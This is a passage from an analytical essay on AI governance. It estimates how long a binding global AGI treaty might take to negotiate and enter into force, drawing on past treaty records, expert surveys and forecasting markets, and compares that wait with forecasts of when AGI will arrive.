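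India had already blocked consensus on the text in Geneva. Australia took it to the General Assembly instead, where 158 states voted in favour and three against (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). A vote can adopt a text over one government's objection, but it cannot make that government ratify it.

Domestic politics also slows ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives several reasons for the AI convention's delay. Governments may need a parliamentary vote, a legal review or new national laws before they can ratify. Signing has also already brought them some good publicity, and ratifying would help to set up a conference of the parties that would interpret the convention and monitor how they carry it out.

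### What the statistical studies found

The best available figures on negotiating time concern trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the announcement of talks and a deal. Their model estimates how quickly talks that are still going after t days reach a deal:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

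Here h₀(t) is the basic rate, each x is a feature of the talks and each β measures that feature's effect. The β for the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642. Doubling the number of partners therefore multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.642), or 0.64, so at any moment the larger group is 36% less likely to finish. Talks between countries in different regions finish at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner.

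World trade rounds also seem to take longer when they have more participants. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, had 123 and took 91 months. But later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of participants does not explain the whole increase.

The formula is a poor guide to how long a global treaty would take. It implies that 190 countries would finish at about one-nineteenth of the rate of two countries, which would mean decades of talks, but WHO's members agreed on the main text of the Pandemic Agreement in 3.5 years. In large negotiations, many countries work through regional groups, and a few countries often do most of the bargaining.

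There is less research on other subjects. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer and non-security negotiations took less time. A treaty on AGI could fall into either category.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on several subjects. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. Governments may bargain less hard over rules that will soon expire. But they may also choose short agreements for easier subjects, in which case adding an expiry date to a difficult treaty would save less time than the comparison suggests.

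*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examined how long states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to ratify when a treaty imposed stronger obligations or when they had active rivals. They were faster when the rules were precise and when the treaty delegated tasks to an outside body. The result on delegation is encouraging for treaties with inspectors, but it covers only the time after negotiators had agreed on a text. For chemical weapons, the argument over inspectors came before that.

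The list from Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, gives a rough benchmark for the time between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force. Among 21 treaties that were not mainly about intellectual property, the median was 1.9 years and the mean 3.4. The mean is too high because the list dates the landmine ban's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting this lowers the mean to 2.9 years and hardly changes the median.

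### Failed and unfinished treaties

An average of treaties already in force leaves out the slowest ones. The same list marked a 2005 convention on choosing courts for business disputes as "not in force" and left it out of the average. The convention entered into force in 2015, more than ten years after adoption, and including it raises the corrected mean from 2.9 years to 3.3. According to the Union of International Associations, only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General were in force in June 1968. An average of those 138 would leave out the other 41, though some of the 41 were presumably recent.

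Averages of negotiating time also leave out efforts that never produced a treaty. All 88 of the trade agreements Moser and Rose studied were signed. The Doha round of world trade talks began in 2001 and has never produced an overall deal. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but sustained negotiations have never begun because the conference works by consensus. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after more than six years, when the United States rejected the draft.

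Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can make use of unfinished cases. It counts each treaty as waiting for as long as anyone has observed it, without assuming when the wait will end. The calculation for the eight treaties in the tables, counting from the mandate, goes as follows:

1. All eight are waiting at the start. Montreal enters into force after 3.8 years, leaving 7/8, or 87.5%, still waiting.
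2. The Non-Proliferation Treaty follows after 4.3 years. One of the seven remaining treaties has finished, so the share still waiting falls to 87.5% × 6/7 = 75%.
3. The AI convention, the Pandemic Agreement and the Cybercrime Convention leave the calculation at 4.8, 4.9 and 6.9 years, because nobody has observed them for longer. The 75% does not change.
4. The high seas agreement enters into force after 8.1 years. Only three treaties have been under observation for that long, so the share falls to 75% × 2/3 = 50%.

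The estimated median is therefore 8.1 years, compared with 6.2 years for the four treaties that have entered into force. Leaving out the treaties not yet in force shortens the estimate by almost two years, although eight hand-picked treaties are far too few to support a forecast. The sample also includes only adopted treaties, so adding failed talks would raise the median further.

### Treaties in force without inspections or major powers

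Negotiators can finish quickly if the states that would object stay away. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons received its mandate in December 2016, and 122 states adopted it the following July. It entered into force in January 2021, about four years after the mandate. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. Even among other states, ratification fell behind the pace of the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction after about three and a half years, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

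The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because it could not enter into force without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. China and France, which also had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Its inspections did not always work either. Iraq was a party, but inspectors learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, 27 years after the treaty entered into force, states agreed on a stronger model for inspections.

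A treaty can also have practical effects before it is in force. The Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, so the AI convention already has some legal weight.

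Entry into force may make less difference than its legal importance suggests. A study summarised by Democracy Without Borders found that treaties outside trade and finance had doubtful benefits if they lacked an enforcement mechanism. Where treaties did have an effect, it seemed to come from states influencing one another's behaviour and norms. Research specifically on entry into force found no effect. For a treaty to restrain a dangerous technology, the date when enforcement starts to work is therefore more useful than the date when the treaty becomes binding, but it is much harder to find in the records.

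## Have experts estimated how long an AI treaty would take?

Experts have apparently not estimated this, though a panel could do so by taking the record of past treaties and adjusting it for what is different about AI. A search of published surveys, Delphi studies and forecasting platforms up to late November 2026 found no panel that had given a date, or probabilities for a series of dates, for a global AGI treaty. The search may have missed a little-known study, but the best-known panels asked about other things. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks, and The Millennium Project asked what global governance of AGI needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its spring 2026 survey lists questions on AGI dates and on what could enable or block AGI by 2040, but none on a treaty.

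### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The closest substitute is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. It was conducted by email from 30 April to 16 June 2026, with respondents drawn from CFR's individual and corporate members and from the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. They do not claim that the sample is representative or report how many people CFR invited.

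These respondents know more about diplomacy than the AI researchers in other surveys. Of those who described themselves, 73% rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at four or five out of five, and 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI that highly. Only 9%, about 21 people, gave governance or international law as their main field. The panel is also geographically unbalanced, with 84% based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, even though the timing of a treaty depends on both the United States and China.

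CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035. The treaty had to impose binding obligations and include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, as nuclear inspections do. This is a better question than any the Millennium Project asked, because it specifies entry into force, a deadline and the kind of obligation. But it doesn't say which countries must join, so a treaty among a few small states would count. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of giving probabilities. The text of the published results gives no figures for these answers. Even if CFR released them, they would cover only 2035, so they could not show whether respondents expected a treaty in 2040 or never.

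Brandt and Segal report how coherent people expected AI governance to be by 2035. On their scale, 100 means all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and 0 means each has its own competing system. The median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50.

That 29 can't be read as a 29% chance of common rules, because people with different expectations could give the same answer. Someone certain that governance will be mostly fragmented, with a few shared standards, could answer 29 while giving a global treaty no chance. Someone else could reach 29 by averaging a 29% chance of full coherence with a 71% chance of complete fragmentation.

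CFR also asked how much each of seven possible events would shift people's estimates if it happened within the next three years. More than 70% thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent. The question assumed that the treaty existed, so the answers don't indicate how likely one is or how long it would take. The majority's answer is also close to true by definition, since CFR uses "coherence" to mean common rules with enforcement. More surprisingly, up to three in ten did not expect a treaty to help, perhaps because they imagined one that the major powers ignored. Brandt and Segal give the direction of the shift but not its size, so we can't tell whether a treaty would move the typical answer from 29 to 35 or to 80.

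Respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent if it happened. CFR overstates this result in a shorter article for general readers, where it writes that more than 70% of respondents consider such an accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents could still think that something else is more likely to come first.

More respondents expected a binding agreement, if one emerged, to come through a bilateral deal between the United States and China than through any other route, though CFR calls such a deal a "dim prospect".

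### What forecasting platforms say

Metaculus has hosted several questions about an AI agreement between the United States and China. The June 2026 forecasts below appeared in lists of related questions beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* and *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*. The older forecasts come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a list beside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023), and Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*.

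| What the United States and China would do | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 |
| Sign a treaty limiting AGI | June 2026 | 5% before 2030 |
| Be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| The same | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Sign such a treaty | Probably 2024 | 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |

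The June 2026 forecasts combine the views of 144 and 110 people. The two older questions each had fewer than 30 forecasters in October 2025, so a few people could have changed those figures a lot. All of the forecasts were made before the US–China agreements of autumn 2026.

The probabilities are lower when the treaty is more demanding. A treaty that "monitors" AI development might require only an annual report, which is much easier to accept than a limit on AGI. Signing is also easier than becoming a party. The earlier forecasters gave a 58% chance that both countries would sign a treaty by 2035, while the later ones gave 25% to 30% that both would be party to one. Some of that gap may come from differences in dates and forecasters, but it makes sense that signing is more likely, because the United States and China both signed the Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it.

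The July 2025 row is the nearest thing to a probability distribution for an AI treaty. It implies that after 2030 the chance of both countries joining, if they have not already, is about 3% a year. If that rate continued past 2040, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2046. For the treaty limiting AGI, a 5% chance over the three and a half years to 2030 is about 1.4% a year, which would not add up to 50% until about 2075. Nobody forecast either date, and a constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since a single disaster could change it. But the calculation shows that a treaty's content can shift its expected date by decades, much as the definition of AGI shifts the date expected for AGI.

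Forecasters think an international organisation is much more likely than a treaty. In October 2025 they gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new AI safety organisation before 2029. Such a body could resemble the observatory that the UN Council's panel recommended.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has clearer rules for some of its questions. In March 2026, bettors on *Will there be an international moratorium* put the chance of a halt to frontier AI development by the end of 2033 at 23%. To count, the halt must be binding or enforced, and it must either stop training above a set level of capability or cap capability or computing power to prevent AGI. But coordinated national policies would count as well as a treaty, and very few people had placed bets, so the 23% deserves almost no weight.

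In another Manifold market, *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, traders bet on whether at least one country will ratify TAISC, a draft treaty on AI, by the end of 2030. The country must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, but the treaty does not have to be in force. One ratification would still be far from a global treaty.

### Do draft agreements give a timetable?

People who draft AI agreements tend to describe when the restrictions should start or stop rather than estimate how long governments would need to agree on them. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which could take years or decades.

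*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* favours an "if-then" agreement, in which states decide now what they will do if AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. Such an agreement might be quicker to negotiate, because a government that thinks AGI is far away could expect it to impose few restrictions for years. Forecasters might confuse the date the treaty takes effect with the date its limits first apply, which could be much later.

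*How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS agreement take?*, a report written at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, forecasts something close to this. It considers whether the United States and China will become alarmed about AI early enough for an international agreement to reduce the risk of extinction. The report is one author's analysis, not the judgement of a panel, but its approach is useful because it treats the wait for political alarm as a separate stage. If governments will only negotiate once they are alarmed, and they may never be, then a forecast must give some probability to a treaty never being agreed.

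### Diplomacy in late 2026

By late November 2026, governments had talked a great deal about AI but had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding global treaty on AGI.

If CFR's respondents are right about the most likely route, the dialogue between the United States and China matters most. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two sides would meet by November. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

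Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. The two leaders promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

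The most specific commitment came out a day later, when Bessent told an interviewer that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, but it was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings recommends a US–China dialogue on AI but describes it as "not a negotiation at all". The current dialogue is therefore not part of negotiating a treaty, although it could build the trust and shared testing methods that a later treaty would need. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

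Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House accord of September. It is not a step towards a treaty, because no government promised anything to another. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation.

The UN meetings that month produced more support for international rules but nothing binding. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that company heads called for common testing standards at the Security Council. The 22 countries could eventually sponsor a negotiating mandate. But the same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

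In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop within the next year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit aimed only for principles and methods that countries could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules. By the close, Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to take it forward.

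At the same summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call. The call is voluntary, but restricting market access is one of the few ways to pressure those who stay out, and it worked for the ozone treaty.

A treaty on autonomous weapons is closer to formal negotiations than one on AGI. In September, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement at a November conference in Geneva on conventional weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Guterres repeated the appeal when the conference opened, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer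 Robots'*. A decision to negotiate would create a mandate for a weapons treaty, which need not restrict how anyone builds AGI. American participation also looks doubtful. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031.

### A question for a future panel

A panel could be asked this:

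> This question is about a treaty that legally requires its parties to enforce agreed limits on the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An international body has the right to inspect whether they comply, and the treaty is in force for at least 60 states, including the United States and China. As of 1 January 2027, what is the probability that these conditions will first be met by the end of 2030? By the end of 2035, 2040 and 2050? What are the probabilities that they will first be met after 2050 and that they will never be met? The answers for "by the end of 2050", "after 2050" and "never" must add up to 100%.

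The number 60 is somewhat arbitrary, but without a minimum, respondents would imagine treaties of very different sizes. Naming the United States and China rules out a treaty that enters into force without the leading AI powers. The requirement for limits and inspections excludes general principles and the Council of Europe's existing AI convention. An if-then treaty would count from the day it bound the required states, even if AI had not yet reached the level that triggers its limits.

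Respondents need a separate "never" option because, as with AGI, a date that assumes the event will happen comes out too early. Suppose a diplomat gives a treaty a 10% chance by 2030, 25% by 2035, 35% by 2040 and 45% by 2050, with 15% for later dates and 40% for never. Her chance of a treaty does not reach 50% until after 2050. If the organisers dropped "never" and scaled her other answers up to 100%, her even-odds date would be about 2037.

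For the same reason, the panel should give probabilities for fixed years. This diplomat gives the treaty only a 60% chance of ever entering into force, so she could not name a year by which it has a 90% chance of doing so.

The organisers should ask for the same probabilities for a negotiating mandate and for adoption of a text. Getting a mandate could easily take longer than the negotiations, in which case drafting a treaty in advance would save little time. They could also ask how a serious AI accident would change the answers, since most of CFR's respondents thought one would bring governments closer together. The panel should include people who have negotiated or ratified arms control treaties, specialists in verifying AI agreements, and enough members from outside the US, including China, that it does not mainly reflect American expectations.

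## How should the two intervals be compared?

Governments deciding how urgently to act need to know the probability that a treaty enters into force before AGI arrives. That probability depends on the uncertainty in both waits as well as their medians. Suppose the median wait is 10 years for a treaty and 16 for AGI. If both waits are as uncertain as the surveys and treaty records suggest, AGI would come first about a third of the time. If experts could predict both dates to within a few years, AGI would have only about a 5% chance of coming first.

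### Adding up the years

Suppose that the two intervals are independent, so that learning one date would tell us nothing about the other. Then

P(treaty first) = Σ P(treaty enters into force in year t) × P(AGI has not arrived by year t)

where the sum runs over every year in which a treaty could enter into force.

Anyone with probabilities for fixed years can use this formula directly. For example, the diplomat gave a treaty a 45% chance of being in force by 2050, with 15% for later dates and 40% for never. Suppose an AI researcher, also asked at the start of 2027, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050. The table groups the years into periods and uses the chance that AGI has not arrived by the middle of each.

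| Period | Treaty enters into force | AGI has not arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The products add up to 31.5%. The possibility of a treaty after 2050 adds at most 4.5 percentage points, because the researcher gives only a 30% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. The treaty therefore has a 32% to 36% chance of entering into force before AGI arrives, even though the diplomat gives it a 60% chance of doing so eventually.

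### A worked example from 2026

If a panel publishes only a median, we have to assume a curve around it. A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice, because it rules out negative waits and allows for very long ones. The logarithm of a lognormal interval follows the ordinary bell curve, and the standard deviation of that logarithm measures how uncertain the interval is. Let A and T be the median waits for AGI and the treaty, and s_A and s_T their spreads. For independent intervals,

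P(treaty first) = Φ[(ln A − ln T) / √(s_A² + s_T²)]

where Φ is the normal cumulative function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula works because the difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the two variances.

The example assumes a treaty median of 10 years and spreads of 1.0 for AGI and 0.7 for the treaty. No panel has estimated these three numbers. Ten years is slightly longer than the 8.1-year median for the eight past treaties, which were timed from a mandate, and AGI has no mandate yet. A spread of 0.7 gives the treaty an even chance of taking between 6 and 16 years. The AGI spread of 1.0 is a compromise between about 0.8, implied by the typical LEAP expert's range, and 1.3 to 1.5, implied by the combined AI Impacts forecast from 2023.

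With an AGI median of 16 years, the calculation is (2.773 − 2.303) / 1.221 = 0.385, and Φ(0.385) is about 65%. The table repeats this calculation for three panels' medians. The last column allows for a 50% chance that states never bring a treaty into force.

| Source of AGI median | Years from 2026 | Treaty first, if there is one | Treaty first, with a 50% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders' summit | 7 | 39% | 19% |
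| AI Impacts | 16 | 65% | 32% |
| LEAP experts | 24 | 76% | 38% |

The panels define AGI differently, which explains some of the difference between 39% and 76%. LEAP's date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, its median is about 31 years away, which raises the 76% to 82%.

The treaty median matters just as much, and there is less evidence for it. With a median of five years, the probabilities in the third column would be 61%, 83% and 90%. With a median of 20 years, they would be 19%, 43% and 56%. So someone who accepts the summit's AGI date could think a treaty will probably come before AGI or probably after it, depending on the treaty median, which no panel has estimated.

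### The chance that there is no treaty

If q is the chance that a treaty never enters into force, the earlier result must be multiplied by (1 − q). If q is 50%, the treaty has at most a 50% chance of entering into force before AGI arrives, however late that is.

The 50% is only an illustration, but recent diplomacy gives little reason to assume q is close to zero. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. States had already been discussing these weapons for more than a decade. A treaty on AGI could face stronger resistance because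 it would restrict a technology with many more uses.

The political obstacles can matter more than the date of AGI. In the AI Impacts row, lowering q from 50% to 30% raises the treaty's chance of coming first from 32% to 45%. Keeping q at 50% and moving the AGI date eight years later, to LEAP's date, raises that chance only to 38%.

### When the two dates affect each other

The intervals are probably not independent. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

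P(treaty first) = Φ[(ln A − ln T) / √(s_A² + s_T² − 2ρ s_A s_T)]

A positive ρ means that an early AGI tends to go with an early treaty. The gap between the two dates then varies less, so whichever has the earlier median is more likely to come first. A negative ρ makes the gap more variable and moves the result towards 50%. These are the results if a treaty does enter into force at some point:

| AGI median | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
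|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| 16 years | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| 24 years | 72% | 76% | 84% |

It is unclear whether ρ is positive or negative. A blog post by the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a rapid jump in AI capabilities might lead states to seek binding agreements, in which case fast progress would shorten both intervals. But fast progress could also make a treaty harder to finish. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that governments' priorities change each time they realise how important AI is, so compromises they have already reached break down. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed once AI became politically important and senior politicians took over.

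An alarming incident is easier to treat as a separate scenario than as a correlation. Suppose that AGI has a median of 7 years, and that an incident with a 30% chance would cut the treaty median from 10 years to 4. The treaty would have a 68% chance of coming first with the incident and 39% without it, or 47% overall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which a "warning shot" from one AI system also persuades countries to restrict large training runs. If an incident led to restrictions that moved the AGI median to 15 years, the treaty's overall chance of coming first would rise to 53%.

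Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that a crisis may be the only way to get rapid progress, because it speeds up decisions and weakens vetoes. One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. States adopted a convention that September, and it took effect in October, but it covered only the reporting of nuclear accidents and needed just three states to join. A broader convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not take effect until 1996. A crisis may therefore produce a narrow agreement within months and still leave a decade of work on the rules that would have prevented the crisis.

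A treaty may also delay AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, warns that even a five-year halt might be too short. Such a delay links early treaties with late AGI, but if it begins when the treaty enters into force, it cannot change which came first, because the treaty already precedes AGI. The formula should therefore use the date on which AGI would arrive without a treaty. Only effects before entry into force, such as a temporary halt while states negotiate, can change the order.

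### Why a forecast is not a deadline

Many forecasts combine the date AGI would arrive without a treaty with the date it would arrive with one. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2034 if governments do nothing and in 2050 if they agree on a treaty in time. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her average date is 2042. A government that used 2042 as its deadline and planned a treaty for 2040 would be six years late, because without an earlier treaty AGI would arrive in 2034. Her average is later than 2034 only because it includes the chance that governments act in time.

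AI Impacts partly avoids this problem in its HLMI question by telling respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Without such a condition, each respondent has to decide whether to allow for new laws and treaties. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AGI dates would change under different diplomatic scenarios. A panel could give one set of probabilities assuming no treaty and another assuming a treaty in force by 2035. Governments could use the first set to plan when to act and compare it with the second to estimate how long a treaty would delay AGI.

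Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may make people complacent. Campaigners who publicise an early date to get diplomats to act sooner may therefore also encourage investors to push companies to move faster.

### Starting early even if AGI is distant

To decide what to do, a government needs to know how much an action would change the probability that a treaty comes before AGI, as well as whether that probability is 39% or 76%. Suppose that waiting two years to start raises the treaty median from 10 years to 12. If there is eventually a treaty, its chance of coming before AGI falls from 39% to 33% with the summit's AGI date, from 65% to 59% with the AI Impacts date and from 76% to 71% with LEAP's. The drop is about five or six percentage points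 in each case, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 has nearly as much reason to avoid the delay as someone who expects it in 2033. A 50% chance of no treaty would halve the drop.

This assumes that starting sooner means finishing sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this some support, arguing that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate and that even superintelligent AI might not speed this up dramatically. If so, governments cannot count on using better AI to catch up later. Tech Policy Press' *A proposed scheme for international diplomacy on AI governance* adds that compromise seems to require less sacrifice while the danger is distant. A country that does not yet know whether it will lead in AGI has less to lose by agreeing to limits.

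Waiting may also make a treaty harder to enforce. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of AI capability with less computing power, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller chip clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that the size of these clusters would fall by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for five years, inspectors would have to monitor clusters 243 times smaller.

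Leicht replies that governments do not yet care enough about AI for an early agreement to last. By the time a treaty was ready to sign, leaders would see AI differently and reopen the bargains their officials had made. He would put most effort into preparing for moments when political incentives suddenly line up. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for a speculative danger takes resources from present problems, and that badly designed early rules can favour large companies over new ones.

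These objections are stronger against settling the detailed rules now than against preparing at all. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend spending on technical expertise, methods of testing AI systems and forums for international coordination, regardless of when AGI arrives. Inspection methods would still be useful if politicians later rewrote the rest of the treaty.

### Using faster instruments

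The comparison can also support a different conclusion from Glenn's, that governments could try something quicker if a global treaty takes too long. Suppose an agreement among a few states takes a median of three years instead of ten, with the same spread. Using the summit's AGI date, the agreement has a 76% chance of coming before AGI, if it is reached at all. A treaty with a ten-year median has the same chance using LEAP's AGI date, which is 17 years later.

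Leicht expects international agreements on AI to be narrow and to follow particular events. His model is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of the United States, China and Russia. He admits that the deal did not last.

The United States and China are the obvious pair to begin with, but quick promises between them may not bind either side. Their leaders' November understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The article uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI.) An unwritten understanding could take effect sooner than a treaty, but it would be much harder to verify or enforce.

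Other countries could act without waiting for either power. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members combine their markets and admit only AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. This could influence American companies even if the United States did not ratify a treaty. It would work less well on systems that a company used only internally or supplied only to its government.

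A commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch argues for the slower route because UN processes let every country take part, including those that do not build powerful models but whose jobs, schools and hospitals AI will change. A small group of countries could write rules that suit itself, and those left out might have little reason to follow them.

This objection is strongest for rules about who benefits from AI. For an emergency limit on the most dangerous projects, it may matter more that the few countries able to build them take part. States could begin with that limit and negotiate the wider rules through the UN, but having the limit in place might reduce the pressure to finish those negotiations. A smaller agreement is more likely to be reached before AGI, but that is not a reason to prefer it if it leaves out the countries or projects that cause the danger.

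### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

A treaty in force before AGI could still fail because its rules are wrong. Leicht compares hurried diplomacy on AI with the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined experts while public anger over the First World War dominated the talks. In one of Glenn's scenarios, countries hastily agree on a treaty after the race to AGI intensifies but give the governance system no power to enforce it, and superintelligence emerges without anyone understanding or controlling it. This would count as a success in the formula if the treaty entered into force before AGI.

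One reply is to write the treaty before the crisis. In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, with red lines settled in advance, because crises produce better rules when institutions and expertise already exist. They suggest drafting the agreements first and leaving disputes over enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until states approve them and bring them into force. That would produce a text sooner, but it could just move the delay to a later stage, as happened with the Pandemic Agreement.

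States also do not need to know the right rules before they start negotiating. The blog post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* points out that when the European Council's president proposed a pandemic treaty, countries had agreed on almost none of its eventual contents. Governments can work out the rules during negotiations, though they may end up agreeing only on the parts that require little of them.

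States could also avoid locking in the wrong rules by agreeing on a framework first. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a convention that starts with general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, as the ozone treaties did. States could then add limits as they learned more about AI. For the comparison with AGI, however, the treaty interval should end when the first protocol with real limits enters into force. If the framework takes six years and the protocol another five, a panel that gave only the framework's date would underestimate the interval by five years.

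Negotiators could also give the rules an end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. That treaty was to last 15 years, with an optional five-year extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Such clauses make a mistaken rule easier to correct and may make reluctant governments more willing to join. But a country that thought it was a year from AGI could use the withdrawal clause to leave six months before the limits mattered most. A fixed term with a scheduled review, and a much longer notice period for withdrawal, would let governments correct mistakes with less of that risk.
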